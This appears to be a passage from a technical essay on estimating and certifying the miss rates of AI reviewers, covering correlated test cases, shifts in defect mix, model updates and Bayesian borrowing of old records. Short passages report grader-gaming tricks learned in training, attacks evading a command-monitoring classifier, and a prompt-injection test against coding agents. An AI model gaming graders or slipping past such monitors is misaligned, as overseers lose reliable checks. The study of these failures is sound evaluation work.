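Suppose an assessor rewrites one bug in 300 ways, by changing variable names and the surrounding code, and the reviewer catches all 300. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on the miss rate. But if a reviewer that recognises this bug in one form recognises it in every form, the other 299 results add no information. The effective sample size is then one, and the upper bound is 95 per cent.

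More often, a test set contains families of similar cases, such as several planted errors made from one template. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. For families of m cases each,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

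The correlation is 0 if results within a family are unrelated, and 1 if the reviewer always catches or misses a whole family. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect, and it tells us how many independent cases would give an equally precise estimate. The table shows the result for 30 families of 10 cases when the reviewer catches all 300.

| Correlation within a family | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound from that sample size | Upper bound from a beta-binomial model |
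|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3 per cent | 3.4 per cent |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 33 | 8.7 per cent | 7.5 per cent |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 9.5 per cent | 9.5 per cent |

The last column is there because Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the usual formula gives only an approximation. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

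Both columns require the assessor to know the correlation, but the assessor cannot estimate it from a record without misses, because the results do not vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for AI evaluations, but these do not help here because they equal zero when every score is the same. The safe choice is to count families. Picking one case at random from each family leaves 30 independent cases, so the bound of 9.5 per cent holds whatever the correlation, provided that the families are independent of each other.

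That choice may not be too cautious, because correlations can be very high. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generated 6,690 questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules. It estimates that the questions are worth only about 130 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.9 between questions from the same rule.

An assessor cannot assume that a correlation measured for one quantity applies to another. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median, but 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. The correlation between false alarms may therefore be a poor guide to the correlation between misses. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* calculates the design effect separately for correct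 and incorrect answers, because pooling them would make an accurate model's verdicts look highly correlated.

A small number of families also gives a poor estimate of how much families differ. Anglin's simulations show that intervals need another correction for this, which reduces the effective sample size by about 8 per cent with 30 families and by half with five.

Cases can also depend on one another without looking alike. Kaur points out that an expert who tries a hundred attacks on a model, basing each on the response to the last, has run one trial. The same is true of a tester who designs each planted error after seeing how the reviewer handled the previous one. An assessor who suspects such dependence but cannot measure it can include that doubt in a Bayesian calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022)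 starts from the assessor's confidence that tests are independent or correlated, then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the bound.

### A rare type that causes most of the harm

Most reviewers miss some types of defect more often than others. A bound on the average miss rate is valid if the tested defects are a random sample of the real mix, but the average can hide a dangerously high miss rate for some types.

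Suppose that 1 per cent of defects cost $1,000,000 each when missed, and the rest cost $1,000 each. A reviewer misses 90 per cent of the expensive defects and 0.1 per cent of the others. For 10,000 defects, the results are as follows.

| | Defects | Missed | Cost if all got through | Cost of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive type | 100 | 90 | $100 million | $90 million |
| Other types | 9,900 | about 10 | $9.9 million | about $10,000 |
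| Total | 10,000 | about 100 | $109.9 million | about $90 million |

The average miss rate is 1 per cent, but the reviewer prevents only 18 per cent of the harm. A test on 3,000 random defects would typically produce about 30 misses and an upper bound of 1.4 per cent, so an assessor could correctly certify a limit of 2 per cent. Anyone reading the 30 misses would probably notice that about 27 were of the same type. A test of 300 defects would produce only about three misses of that type, too few to establish a pattern.

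The assessor could instead weight each defect by its cost and try to bound the share of harm that gets through. But almost all the weight would then fall on the three expensive defects, so the 300 cases would have an effective sample size of less than four. This uses a standard formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares.

Testing the more serious type of error separately would solve the problem, but only if the assessor knows that the type exists. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) describes medical datasets with unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model does much worse. Performance differed by up to 20 per cent on clinically important subsets, which tended to be rare, poorly labelled or visually subtle. Auditing a model's errors helped to find such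 subsets, as did unsupervised learning, in which software groups similar cases without using labels.

Omissions are an obvious candidate for a hidden type of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether AI models could detect flaws in chains of reasoning. Missing steps were harder to detect than contradictions or fabrications for every model, and also for people, probably because a missing step leaves nothing on the page to question. An AI reviewer could therefore catch nearly all the wrong steps in a set of plans and overlook many of the missing ones. If the people who label the test cases also overlook those omissions, they will not be counted as misses.

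### When the author changes

A new author can change the mix of defects even if the reviewer stays the same. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 AI models check one another's answers to questions with known solutions. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, missed 32 per cent of the wrong mathematical solutions written by a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, but 83 per cent of those written by a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every author model got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors were not simply confined to harder problems.

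Zhou and colleagues explain that weaker models often contradict themselves, while stronger ones carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. These models are old, and current reviewers may have much lower miss rates. But the pattern held across three subject areas and nearly all the checkers, so a reviewer's record on one author's work is weak evidence of how it will do on a more capable author's. The escape rate can still fall, because stronger authors make fewer errors. In this example, it would fall if the stronger author made less than 39 per cent as many errors as the weaker one.

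A more recent experiment suggests that it also matters whether the reviewer and the author are the same model. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 to review programs and correct any bugs without running them. It repaired 26 of 33 faulty programs by GPT-5.5, but only 3 of 10 of its own. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, although Claude's own faulty programs were probably for problems that it found especially hard. These are also repair rates, and a reviewer might notice a bug without managing to fix it. Still, a team that certified Claude on GPT-5.5's code should not assume that the result holds for code that Claude writes.

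Training an author on the reviewer's verdicts changes the mix of defects more systematically. Suppose each batch of work contains 90 defects of a type the reviewer misses 1 per cent of the time and 10 of a type it misses half the time. On average, it misses 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 of the 100. Developers then train the author to avoid flags, which removes 80 of the easily caught defects and none of the others. The reviewer now misses an average of 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 of the remaining 20, so its miss rate has risen from about 6 to 26 per cent.

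Slightly fewer defects get through than before, so the training did no harm. But a 10 per cent limit on the miss rate, certified on the old work, no longer holds. Someone watching the reviewer's flags would not notice, because the number of real defects flagged in each batch falls from about 94 to 15, which looks like a sixfold improvement in the work.

Training can also teach an author to make defects harder to catch. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with imperfect AI graders, reports a case in which 43 per cent of an author's gain in reward vanished once its answers were rephrased, so much of the apparent improvement was in the wording. The review also reports that tricks as simple as adding a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the share of wrong answers accepted to 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 6.0 per cent for OpenAI's o1. Training that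 rewards acceptance would reinforce any such trick the author happened to produce.

### The operational profile

In software engineering, an operational profile is a probability distribution over the inputs that a program will receive in use. Musa set out the idea in a 1993 article. For an AI reviewer, the relevant part of the profile is the mix of defects in the user's work. As in the reweighting formula for planted errors, the overall miss rate depends on each type's share of the defects, so two users of the same reviewer can have different miss rates.

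*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, November 2026) argues on these grounds that an assessor should certify a language model only for specified users and conditions of use. Users differ in the tasks they bring, how they word them and what they count as a failure. In one experiment the paper cites, changing only the format of the prompts, and not their meaning, shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points.

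*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that Zhao co-wrote, tested models on two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o answered 90.9 per cent correctly on one set and 55.2 per cent on the other. That implies an error rate of about 13 per cent for a user who draws 10 per cent of questions from the harder set, and about 41 per cent for a user who draws 90 per cent from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 per cent on the same sets, so its error rate would be about 11 per cent for the first user and 15 per cent for the second.

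Zhao's claim must be true of any system that fails more often on some kinds of input than on others, but the size of the effect depends on how much its failure rates differ. The profiles in this example are hypothetical, and Zhao presents the proposal as a research agenda and gives no new data on how much real users differ. The practical advice is still sound, because an assessor cannot know that a reviewer is equally reliable on all kinds of defect without testing each kind.

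Wohlin (1995) says in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* that when usage changes, the old reliability figure is more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic. Testers remove faults mainly from the most heavily used parts of a program, so a new pattern of use shifts work to parts they tested less. The same can happen to an AI reviewer if its developers adjust its instructions to catch the most common defects in the test set.

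Wohlin proposes recalculating reliability for a new usage profile without repeating the tests. In a worked example, a program meets a requirement of 50 time units between failures, and an estimated eight faults remain. Simulating a new usage profile produces seven failures, six of them after gaps of 30 time units or less, so the program no longer meets the requirement. The method requires an estimate of how many faults remain in each part of the program, which Wohlin suggests making with capture-recapture or measures of code complexity. The method could therefore miss the faults that are hardest to find.

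### Declaring the mix

An assessor can answer many of these objections by stating which mix of cases the bound applies to and reweighting the results to that mix, as with planted errors. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of two testers who measure the same classifier's accuracy at 94 and 86 per cent because they use different proportions of cats and dogs. When they reweight their results to the actual ratio in Germany, both get 90.7 per cent.

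The drawback is that the certificate covers less. Zhao's example claim applies only to one version of a customer-support system, handling billing disputes for one population of customers during a stated period. Anyone else who wants to rely on it would have to show that their own work has a similar mix of cases. For an AI reviewer, that means knowing which defects occur in the work, including those nobody has caught.

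A certificate that covers every mix of error types needs more evidence than one for a single mix. In the earlier example, the reviewer caught 100 planted errors of each of three types, and the upper bound on its miss rate depended on the mix. A certificate for every mix must allow for a user whose defects are all of one type, so its upper bound is 3 per cent. To lower that to 1 per cent, the reviewer must catch 299 planted errors of each type, or 897 in total. The assessor needs no further correction for testing three types if a miss on any of them is enough to refuse the certificate, because a type with a true miss rate above 1 per cent would then have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing its own test.

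Even this certificate assumes that the miss rate within each type of error stays the same. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the checker missed 32 per cent of one author's wrong solutions and 83 per cent of the other's, yet an assessor might well have put them all into a single type, "mathematical errors". The certificate would have to name the authors as well, and it would no longer apply when a user switched to a new author.

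Reweighting also does not help with cases that are missing from the test, such as types of error that nobody planted. Kaur shows that a test with no failures places no limit on failures in use unless the assessor assumes some link between the mix of cases in the test and the mix in use, because all the failures could lie in an area that the test barely covered. For example, the assessor could assume that at most 5 per cent of defects in use will be unfamiliar. The overall bound then cannot fall below 5 per cent, however many familiar defects the assessor tests.

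When a reviewer has many customers, the certified limit on its miss rate also depends on whose mix of defects is declared. A random sample of the defects in customers' code changes that OpenAI's code reviewer checks would represent those customers as a group. A limit certified on that sample could be correct for the group but far too low for a customer whose bugs are mostly of the kinds the reviewer tends to miss.

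## What happens to the record when the model is updated?

Under the strictest rule, an update resets a reviewer's record to zero, because the defects the old version caught are evidence only about that version. AI developers now release models every few months or even weeks, so this rule limits how low a miss rate anyone can certify from ordinary use.

### The strict rule

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets engineers cite a system's past use as evidence of its reliability only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Under this rule, the good behaviour of a slightly different version does not count as evidence.

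The rule follows from assuming, as every bound so far does, that the reviewer has one fixed miss rate. Any change to the reviewer could change that rate, and the old results would then no longer describe the current reviewer. Salako and colleagues accept this reasoning but think it fair to call the rule "too Draconian". They argue that small changes can make a system much less reliable but rarely do, so the old record is only a little less relevant after an update. It is hard to work out how much less.

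Suppose that ten successive versions of a reviewer each catch 25 defects without a miss. Under the strict rule, the upper bound on each version's miss rate is about 11 per cent. Together, the 250 catches support a bound of 1.2 per cent on the average miss rate of the ten versions. It seems wasteful to ignore this evidence when assessing the eleventh version, but one of the ten could have a miss rate well above the average, and so could the eleventh, which is untested.

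Starting from zero is not always cautious either, because it discards old misses along with old catches. When safety-critical software fails, engineers usually fix it and reassess it from scratch. Salako and colleagues warn that the new assessment may be too optimistic if it ignores the earlier fault. Suppose a developer updates a reviewer after every miss, and none of the updates changes its true miss rate. The current version's record will never contain a miss, and sooner or later one version will catch enough defects in a row to pass, as would happen if an assessor kept restarting a failed test. An assessor who applies the strict rule should still ask why the developer replaced the earlier versions.

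### The lowest bound a version can reach

Suppose that people confirm *d* defective cases a year among those the reviewer handles, and that each version stays in use for *L* years. A version then meets about *dL* confirmed defects in its lifetime. If it catches them all, the rule of three gives

best possible 95 per cent bound ≈ 3/(dL)

With 50 defects a year and a lifetime of six months, the version meets 25 defects. If it catches all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is 12 per cent by the formula and 11 per cent by the exact calculation. Even a perfect reviewer would reach 11 per cent only on its last day in use, and halfway through its life its bound would be about 21 per cent. A single miss would raise the final bound to about 18 per cent.

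The table gives the lowest bound that a version can reach without a miss.

| Confirmed defects a year | In use for seven weeks | In use for six months | In use for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 per cent | 11 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| 500 | 4.4 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 5,000 | 0.4 per cent | 0.12 per cent | 0.06 per cent |

For serious errors, *d* may be very small. If the reviewer in the running example handles its million cases in a year, it will see five serious defects in that time. Even if it catches all five, the upper bound on its miss rate for serious errors will be 45 per cent.

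Delays in discovering defects raise the ceiling. If it takes *t* years to find out which passed cases were defective, only cases from the first *L* − *t* years can contribute while the version is still in use, and the ceiling becomes 3/(d(L − t)). Breast screening programmes usually wait two years for interval cancers to appear. If they replaced their software every 18 months, no version would have a complete record before it was withdrawn.

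The ceiling applies only to defects that the reviewer encounters in ordinary use. An assessor can run hundreds of planted errors through a new version in an afternoon, but how well the result reflects the real miss rate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

### How long versions last

AI developers publish dates after which customers can no longer use a model. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and similar pages by OpenAI and Google Cloud. Some start dates are taken from the model's name and can differ slightly from the public release date.

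| Model | Start | Actual or scheduled end | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 months |

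Some older models lasted longer. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have been available for 29 months when OpenAI withdraws it in January 2027. But if a model lasts 16 months and a reviewer built on it encounters 50 confirmed defects a year, the lowest upper bound it can establish on its miss rate is 4.4 per cent. To certify a 1 per cent limit in that time, the reviewer would need to encounter about 225 defects a year and catch them all.

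These lifetimes are upper limits for customers who stay with one model as long as they can. A team that always moves to the newest model uses each one for much less time. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to the community-maintained list endoflife.date. Anthropic promises not to retire its current models before certain dates, which appear to be one year after each model's release. If they are, Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, six to ten weeks apart.

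Products can also drop a model long before its developer withdraws it altogether. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release in November 2025. Software developers could still use it through OpenAI's API.

### Which changes make a new version?

New model weights are the most obvious change, but a reviewer's miss rate also depends on its instructions, thresholds and tools. In Lijo's experiment with financial briefs, changing one number in the prompt made a reviewer that had caught every planted error miss most of them. *L* is therefore the time between changes of any kind. If a team edits its reviewer's instructions every month, each version reviews only about four of the year's 50 defects, and the bound on its miss rate cannot fall below about 53 per cent, even if the weights stay the same for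 16 months.

Anthropic's command classifier shows that changing the information a reviewer receives can change which attacks it misses. After Apollo Research found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of the attacks the old version had caught.

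Suppose the old version missed 12 of every 100 attacks. By those proportions, the new version would miss about 6 of those 12 and about 2 of the other 88, so roughly a quarter of its misses would be attacks that the old version caught. The new version would miss fewer attacks overall, but even a perfect record for the old version on some kind of attack would not guarantee that the new version catches it.

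Some changes cannot raise the miss rate. If a reviewer flags cases that score 10 or higher and its developer lowers the threshold to 8, it will still flag everything it flagged before, as long as the scores don't change. The old upper bound on the miss rate remains valid, and only the false alarm rate needs a new test. The strict rule makes no exception for such changes, so it discards valid evidence for no benefit.

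Users may not know that a model has changed. Google Cloud offers model names that automatically switch to the latest stable version. Iacono (2026) notes in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that one name can also cover several models, since Anthropic could route some requests for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. A record collected under such a name may mix results from different versions, which nobody can separate later unless the system logged which model handled each case.

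Researchers often leave out this information too. Iacono examined 40 studies of generative AI, and only seven identified the exact version tested. He selected the studies for variety, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

### Results that arrive after the update

The MASAI trial took so long that a newer version of its software, Transpara, was in use before the final results came out. The trial used version 1.7. The last women enrolled in December 2022, so their two years of follow-up would have ended in December 2024. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use that same month, according to Larsen and colleagues. The final results, including the interval cancers, came out in January 2026.

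Version 2.1 had a different architecture from version 1.7, and its developer had trained it on images from a wider range of equipment and screening centres. The same threshold also selects a different group of women. In Larsen and colleagues' data, version 1.7 gave the top score of 10 to 11,963 examinations, and version 2.1 gave it to 12,605. A programme that copied MASAI's rule of sending those examinations to two radiologists would therefore have about 5 per cent more of them to read twice.

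Under the strict rule, MASAI provides no evidence about the miss rate with version 2.1, and a second trial could take another five years. But the rule is too harsh when applied to the whole trial. Iacono argues that findings about accuracy can go out of date with the next release, while findings about people and how they work often last longer. The idea of letting software decide which examinations need a second radiologist probably still holds after an update, but the measured sensitivity of 80.5 per cent may not.

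Tests of AI agents are much faster, but a product can still be updated before the results are published. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare command reviewers and published the results on 7 August 2026. The testers used the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July. They hid malicious instructions in material that the coding agents would read, and tried each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models protected by Anthropic's classifier, while 5.8 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol protected by OpenAI's reviewer. According to a footnote, OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before publication, which "could change the results".

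One side of the comparison was already out of date when the results were published, only three weeks after the versions were chosen. The other side soon was too. Judging by Anthropic's retirement dates, all three Claude models in the test had successors by the end of September. The results still fairly describe the products tested in July, though attack success depends on the agent as well as its reviewer, and Anthropic sells one of the products. They were weak evidence about either product for a customer choosing between the two in October.

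### How regulators treat updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is less strict about changes to medical software. For most devices, a manufacturer needs new authorisation if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Smaller changes generally only need documenting.

Since December 2022, US law has also let manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The 2024 edition specifies that the manufacturer must set the criteria for passing the tests beforehand. A plan can cover software that updates itself automatically. If a change falls outside the plan or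 fails its tests, the manufacturer must make a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain software to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a preset margin of the original. StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* describes an FDA example of this kind. How much protection this gives depends on the margin and the number of defective cases in the test. Suppose the original software had a sensitivity of 90 per cent and the new version catches 90 of 100 known cancers. With 95 per cent confidence, the new version's sensitivity is above 83.6 per cent. That satisfies a margin of 7 percentage points but not one of 5, even though its measured sensitivity matches the original's.

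Under a plan like this, the manufacturer runs a fresh test on the new version instead of carrying over the old record. The FDA has already reviewed the test's size and pass mark. Testing is quicker than waiting for defects to turn up in use, but it relies on the test cases resembling real ones.

Many devices reach the US market because their manufacturer shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. If each version may be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity could fall by 10 points over five updates, even though every version passed its test. The law limits this decline, according to FDA guidance. If the predicate had a change control plan, a manufacturer must compare its new device with the predicate as the FDA originally authorised it, not as later modified under the plan. The decline could still happen across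 a series of separately authorised devices, since each can serve as a predicate for the next.

Someone responsible for an AI code reviewer could adopt the same safeguards without a regulator. They would decide in advance which changes to allow and what test each new version must pass, and they would compare every new version with the one they originally certified.

Other countries may follow the American model. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how regulators can adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The rules for devices built on generative AI are less settled. In August, FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper to gather views on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

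### Freezing a version

An organisation can protect its reviewer's record by freezing the model at one version, but how much this helps depends on how quickly defects arrive. At 5,000 confirmed defects a year, a good version can make the 299 catches needed for a 1 per cent limit in about three weeks, so there is little need to freeze it. At 500 a year, it takes about seven months, and a team that freezes a model with a 16-month lifetime would have about nine months of certified use. At 50 a year, it takes six years, which is longer than any model in the table will be available.

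An organisation that freezes its reviewer gives up the improvement an update would bring. If the reviewer faced 100 attacks a year like those in Apollo's test, Anthropic's older classifier would let through about five more than the newer one. It makes little sense to accept those misses just to measure the older classifier's miss rate more precisely. Freezing is easier to justify when the current version already meets the required limit and an unusually bad update could do great harm.

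Customers of AI companies cannot keep using the same version indefinitely. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retires models because keeping them available is costly and complicated. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. In 60 days, a reviewer that meets 50 defects a year would see about eight. A team that waited for the notice before trying a replacement could not get the upper bound on the replacement's miss rate below about 31 per cent, even if the replacement caught all eight. OpenAI normally gives six months' notice for its main models, but as little as two weeks for previews. It also offers some customers dedicated capacity so that they can keep using a model after its shutdown date. An organisation that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers can keep it for as long as it likes.

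The work a reviewer checks can also change, even if the reviewer itself is frozen. IEC 61508 requires identical conditions as well as an identical system. A code reviewer's conditions change whenever the programmers switch to a new coding agent, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

A compromise is to run the old and new versions side by side and flag a case if either of them flags it. The pair can miss a defect only if the old version misses it, so the old version's upper bound on the miss rate still holds for the pair on the same kind of work. Meanwhile, the new version builds up its own record. The organisation pays for two reviews of every case and handles false alarms from both, and the arrangement must end when the developer withdraws the old model. If the organisation starts when the new version comes out, it may have many months of overlap. At 50 defects a year, six months would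 bring the new version's upper bound down to 11 per cent if it catches every defect.

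## Can an earlier version's record count as evidence for a new one?

An earlier version's record can count as evidence for a new one, but how much depends on how far the two versions' miss rates might differ. The strict rule gives the old record no weight. At the other extreme, an assessor can assume that the update left the miss rate unchanged and combine the two records. Statisticians have developed several methods between these extremes. Each reduces the new testing needed by relying on a judgement about the update that the assessor must be able to defend.

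### Pooling the two records

Suppose the old version caught all 300 defective cases it was given, and the new version has caught all 50 so far. If both have the same miss rate, the assessor can pool the 350 results, and the upper bound on that rate is about 0.85 per cent. With the new version's 50 results alone, the upper bound is 5.8 per cent.

Pooling the two versions' records is reasonable when a change cannot affect the verdicts, such as a new layout for the page that displays them. After retraining, pooling can hide a serious decline. If the new version's true miss rate is 5 per cent, it will typically miss two or three of its first 50 defective cases. But three misses in a pooled record of 350 defective cases give an upper bound of about 2.2 per cent, less than half the true rate.

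### Counting each old case as a fraction

The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, counts each old case as a fraction of a new one. The assessor chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and raises the likelihood of the old data to that power. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior* gives the result for yes-or-no data. If the assessor starts from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the old record changes it to

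Beta(a + w × old misses, b + w × old catches)

If every miss rate is equally plausible at the start (a = b = 1), and the old version caught all 300 of its errors and the new version all n of its own, the 95 per cent upper limit on the new version's miss rate is about 3/(300w + n + 1).

| Weight | Limit before any new tests | Limit after 50 new catches | New catches needed for a 1 per cent limit | Chance that a version with a true miss rate of 1 per cent passes |
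|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 per cent | 0.85 per cent | 0 | 100 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2.0 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 148 | 23 per cent |
| 0.1 | 9.2 per cent | 3.6 per cent | 268 | 7 per cent |
| 0 | 95 per cent | 5.7 per cent | 298 | 5 per cent |

As the last column shows, using a weight of 0.5 cuts the number of catches the new version needs by about half, but makes a version exactly at the limit more than four times as likely to pass. Such a version was already unlikely if the weight is right, but if the weight is too high, the certificate is much weaker than "95 per cent" implies.

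Drug regulators face the same trade-off when a company wants to reuse data from earlier trials. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), includes examples of this "borrowing". Ji (2026) writes in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that companies should justify their priors and work out in advance how the trial design will perform. An assessor of an AI reviewer could do the same by fixing the weight and calculating the last column before testing the new version.

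Giving the old record a low weight can be the less cautious choice, because it discounts old misses as well as old catches. If the old version had missed 30 of 300 defects and the new one caught its first 50, the expected miss rate would be 8.8 per cent at a weight of 1 but 4.9 per cent at 0.1.

### What could justify a weight?

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best predictions on average. For N old cases with two possible outcomes, it is

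w = 1/(2ND + 1)

where D measures how much the two versions differ. If the old miss rate is p and the new one is q,

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the versions are identical, D is zero and every old case counts in full. If the old version misses 1 per cent of defects and the new one misses 2 per cent, D is about 0.0031, and 300 old cases count as about 105 new ones. Even 30,000 old cases would count as only about 160, because the total cannot exceed 1/(2D). This cap is about 10,500 cases if the new version misses 1.1 per cent of defects, and 20 if it misses 5 per cent. So unless the update changed almost nothing, a very long record of the old version adds little to a moderately long one.

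An assessor can't get the weight from the formula alone, because calculating D requires the new version's miss rate. A rough guess may be enough, since Reznik finds that using twice the best weight makes predictions only slightly worse. Counting old cases in full can be much worse. In one of the paper's examples, the event rate was 30 per cent in 1,000 old cases and 50 per cent in the new ones, and the prediction error was about 20 times as large with full weight as with the best weight. The formula is also designed to make predictions accurate on average, not to limit the chance of certifying a bad reviewer. Reznik checked it on event rates between 20 and 50 per cent, so it may be less accurate for rare misses.

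Two versions provide too little data to estimate how much weight the old record should get. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, start with every weight from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Even when the old and new results agree perfectly and both samples are very large, the average weight rises only from 0.5 to about 0.6. They suggest this happens because the number of data sets determines how much anyone can learn about the differences between them, however many cases each one contains.

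Clean records are especially uninformative about how much weight the old version's record should get. After the old version has caught 300 defects and missed none, the probability that the new version catches all of its first 25 is 92 per cent if the right weight is 1 and 55 per cent if it is 0.1. Those 25 catches would therefore favour full weight over one-tenth weight by a factor of only 1.7.

### Learning from several versions

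A hierarchical model treats each version's miss rate as a draw from a common distribution. It estimates that distribution, including how much versions differ, from the records of several earlier versions. If those versions had similar miss rates, the next one probably will too, so their records count for more.

This provides a principled basis for a weight. Suppose that the old version's estimated rate has a sampling variance of s², and that the difference between successive versions' true rates has a variance of v. As a prediction of the new rate, the old estimate then has a variance of s² + v. A power prior inflates the old variance to s²/w, so the two approaches agree when

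w = s²/(s² + v)

Pawel and colleagues note that this correspondence is exact for normally distributed data. A longer old record reduces s² but leaves v unchanged, so each old case gets less weight, as in Reznik's formula.

The difficulty is estimating v. Suppose an assessor knew the true miss rates of four past versions exactly, and those rates typically differed from their average by a factor of 1.5. On the usual assumption that the logarithms of the rates are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for the typical factor would run from 1.3 to 4.5. Real records are much less informative because they provide only estimates of the four rates. If all four records are clean, the versions could have identical miss rates, or rates that differ greatly but are all very low.

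Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, calculated how much the good records of earlier products should raise confidence in a new one. They assumed that three earlier products had each handled 10 million demands without failing. Under a range of vague priors, the chance that a fourth product would also survive 10 million demands was about 75 per cent. If the fourth product had already survived 10 million demands, its chance of surviving another 10 million was over 90 per cent, even without the records of the other three.

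Littlewood and Wright conjecture that under priors like these the probability tends to (k − 1)/k for the kth product. If so, it would take 19 flawless predecessors to reach 95 per cent. The model gave much higher figures only when the assessor was already confident. Under one such prior, the three earlier products raised the probability from 96.9 to 97.0 per cent, so nearly all of the confidence came from the prior.

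### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't require a complete prior. The assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion among all the priors consistent with those beliefs. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to replacing systems such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. It estimates the probability that the new system fails when it has to act. For an AI reviewer, this is the probability that it misses a defective case.

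In one of their examples, the assessor holds two beliefs:

- There is a 99 per cent probability that the old version's miss rate is at most 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.
- There is a 90 per cent probability that the new version's miss rate is no higher than the old one's.

The table gives the worst-case expected miss rate, which is the highest probability, consistent with these beliefs, that the reviewer will miss the next defective case. The last column shows the expected miss rate for an assessor who ignores the old version and starts by treating every miss rate as equally plausible.

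| New catches without a miss | Worst case using the old record | Using only the new record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

The first figure is easy to reproduce. The assessor has a 10 per cent doubt that the new version is no worse and a 1 per cent doubt about the old version's rate. In the worst case these doubts never coincide, so they add up to an 11 per cent chance that the new version misses everything. The other 89 per cent goes to a miss rate of exactly 0.001, the highest that the two beliefs allow when both are true:

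0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001 = 0.11089

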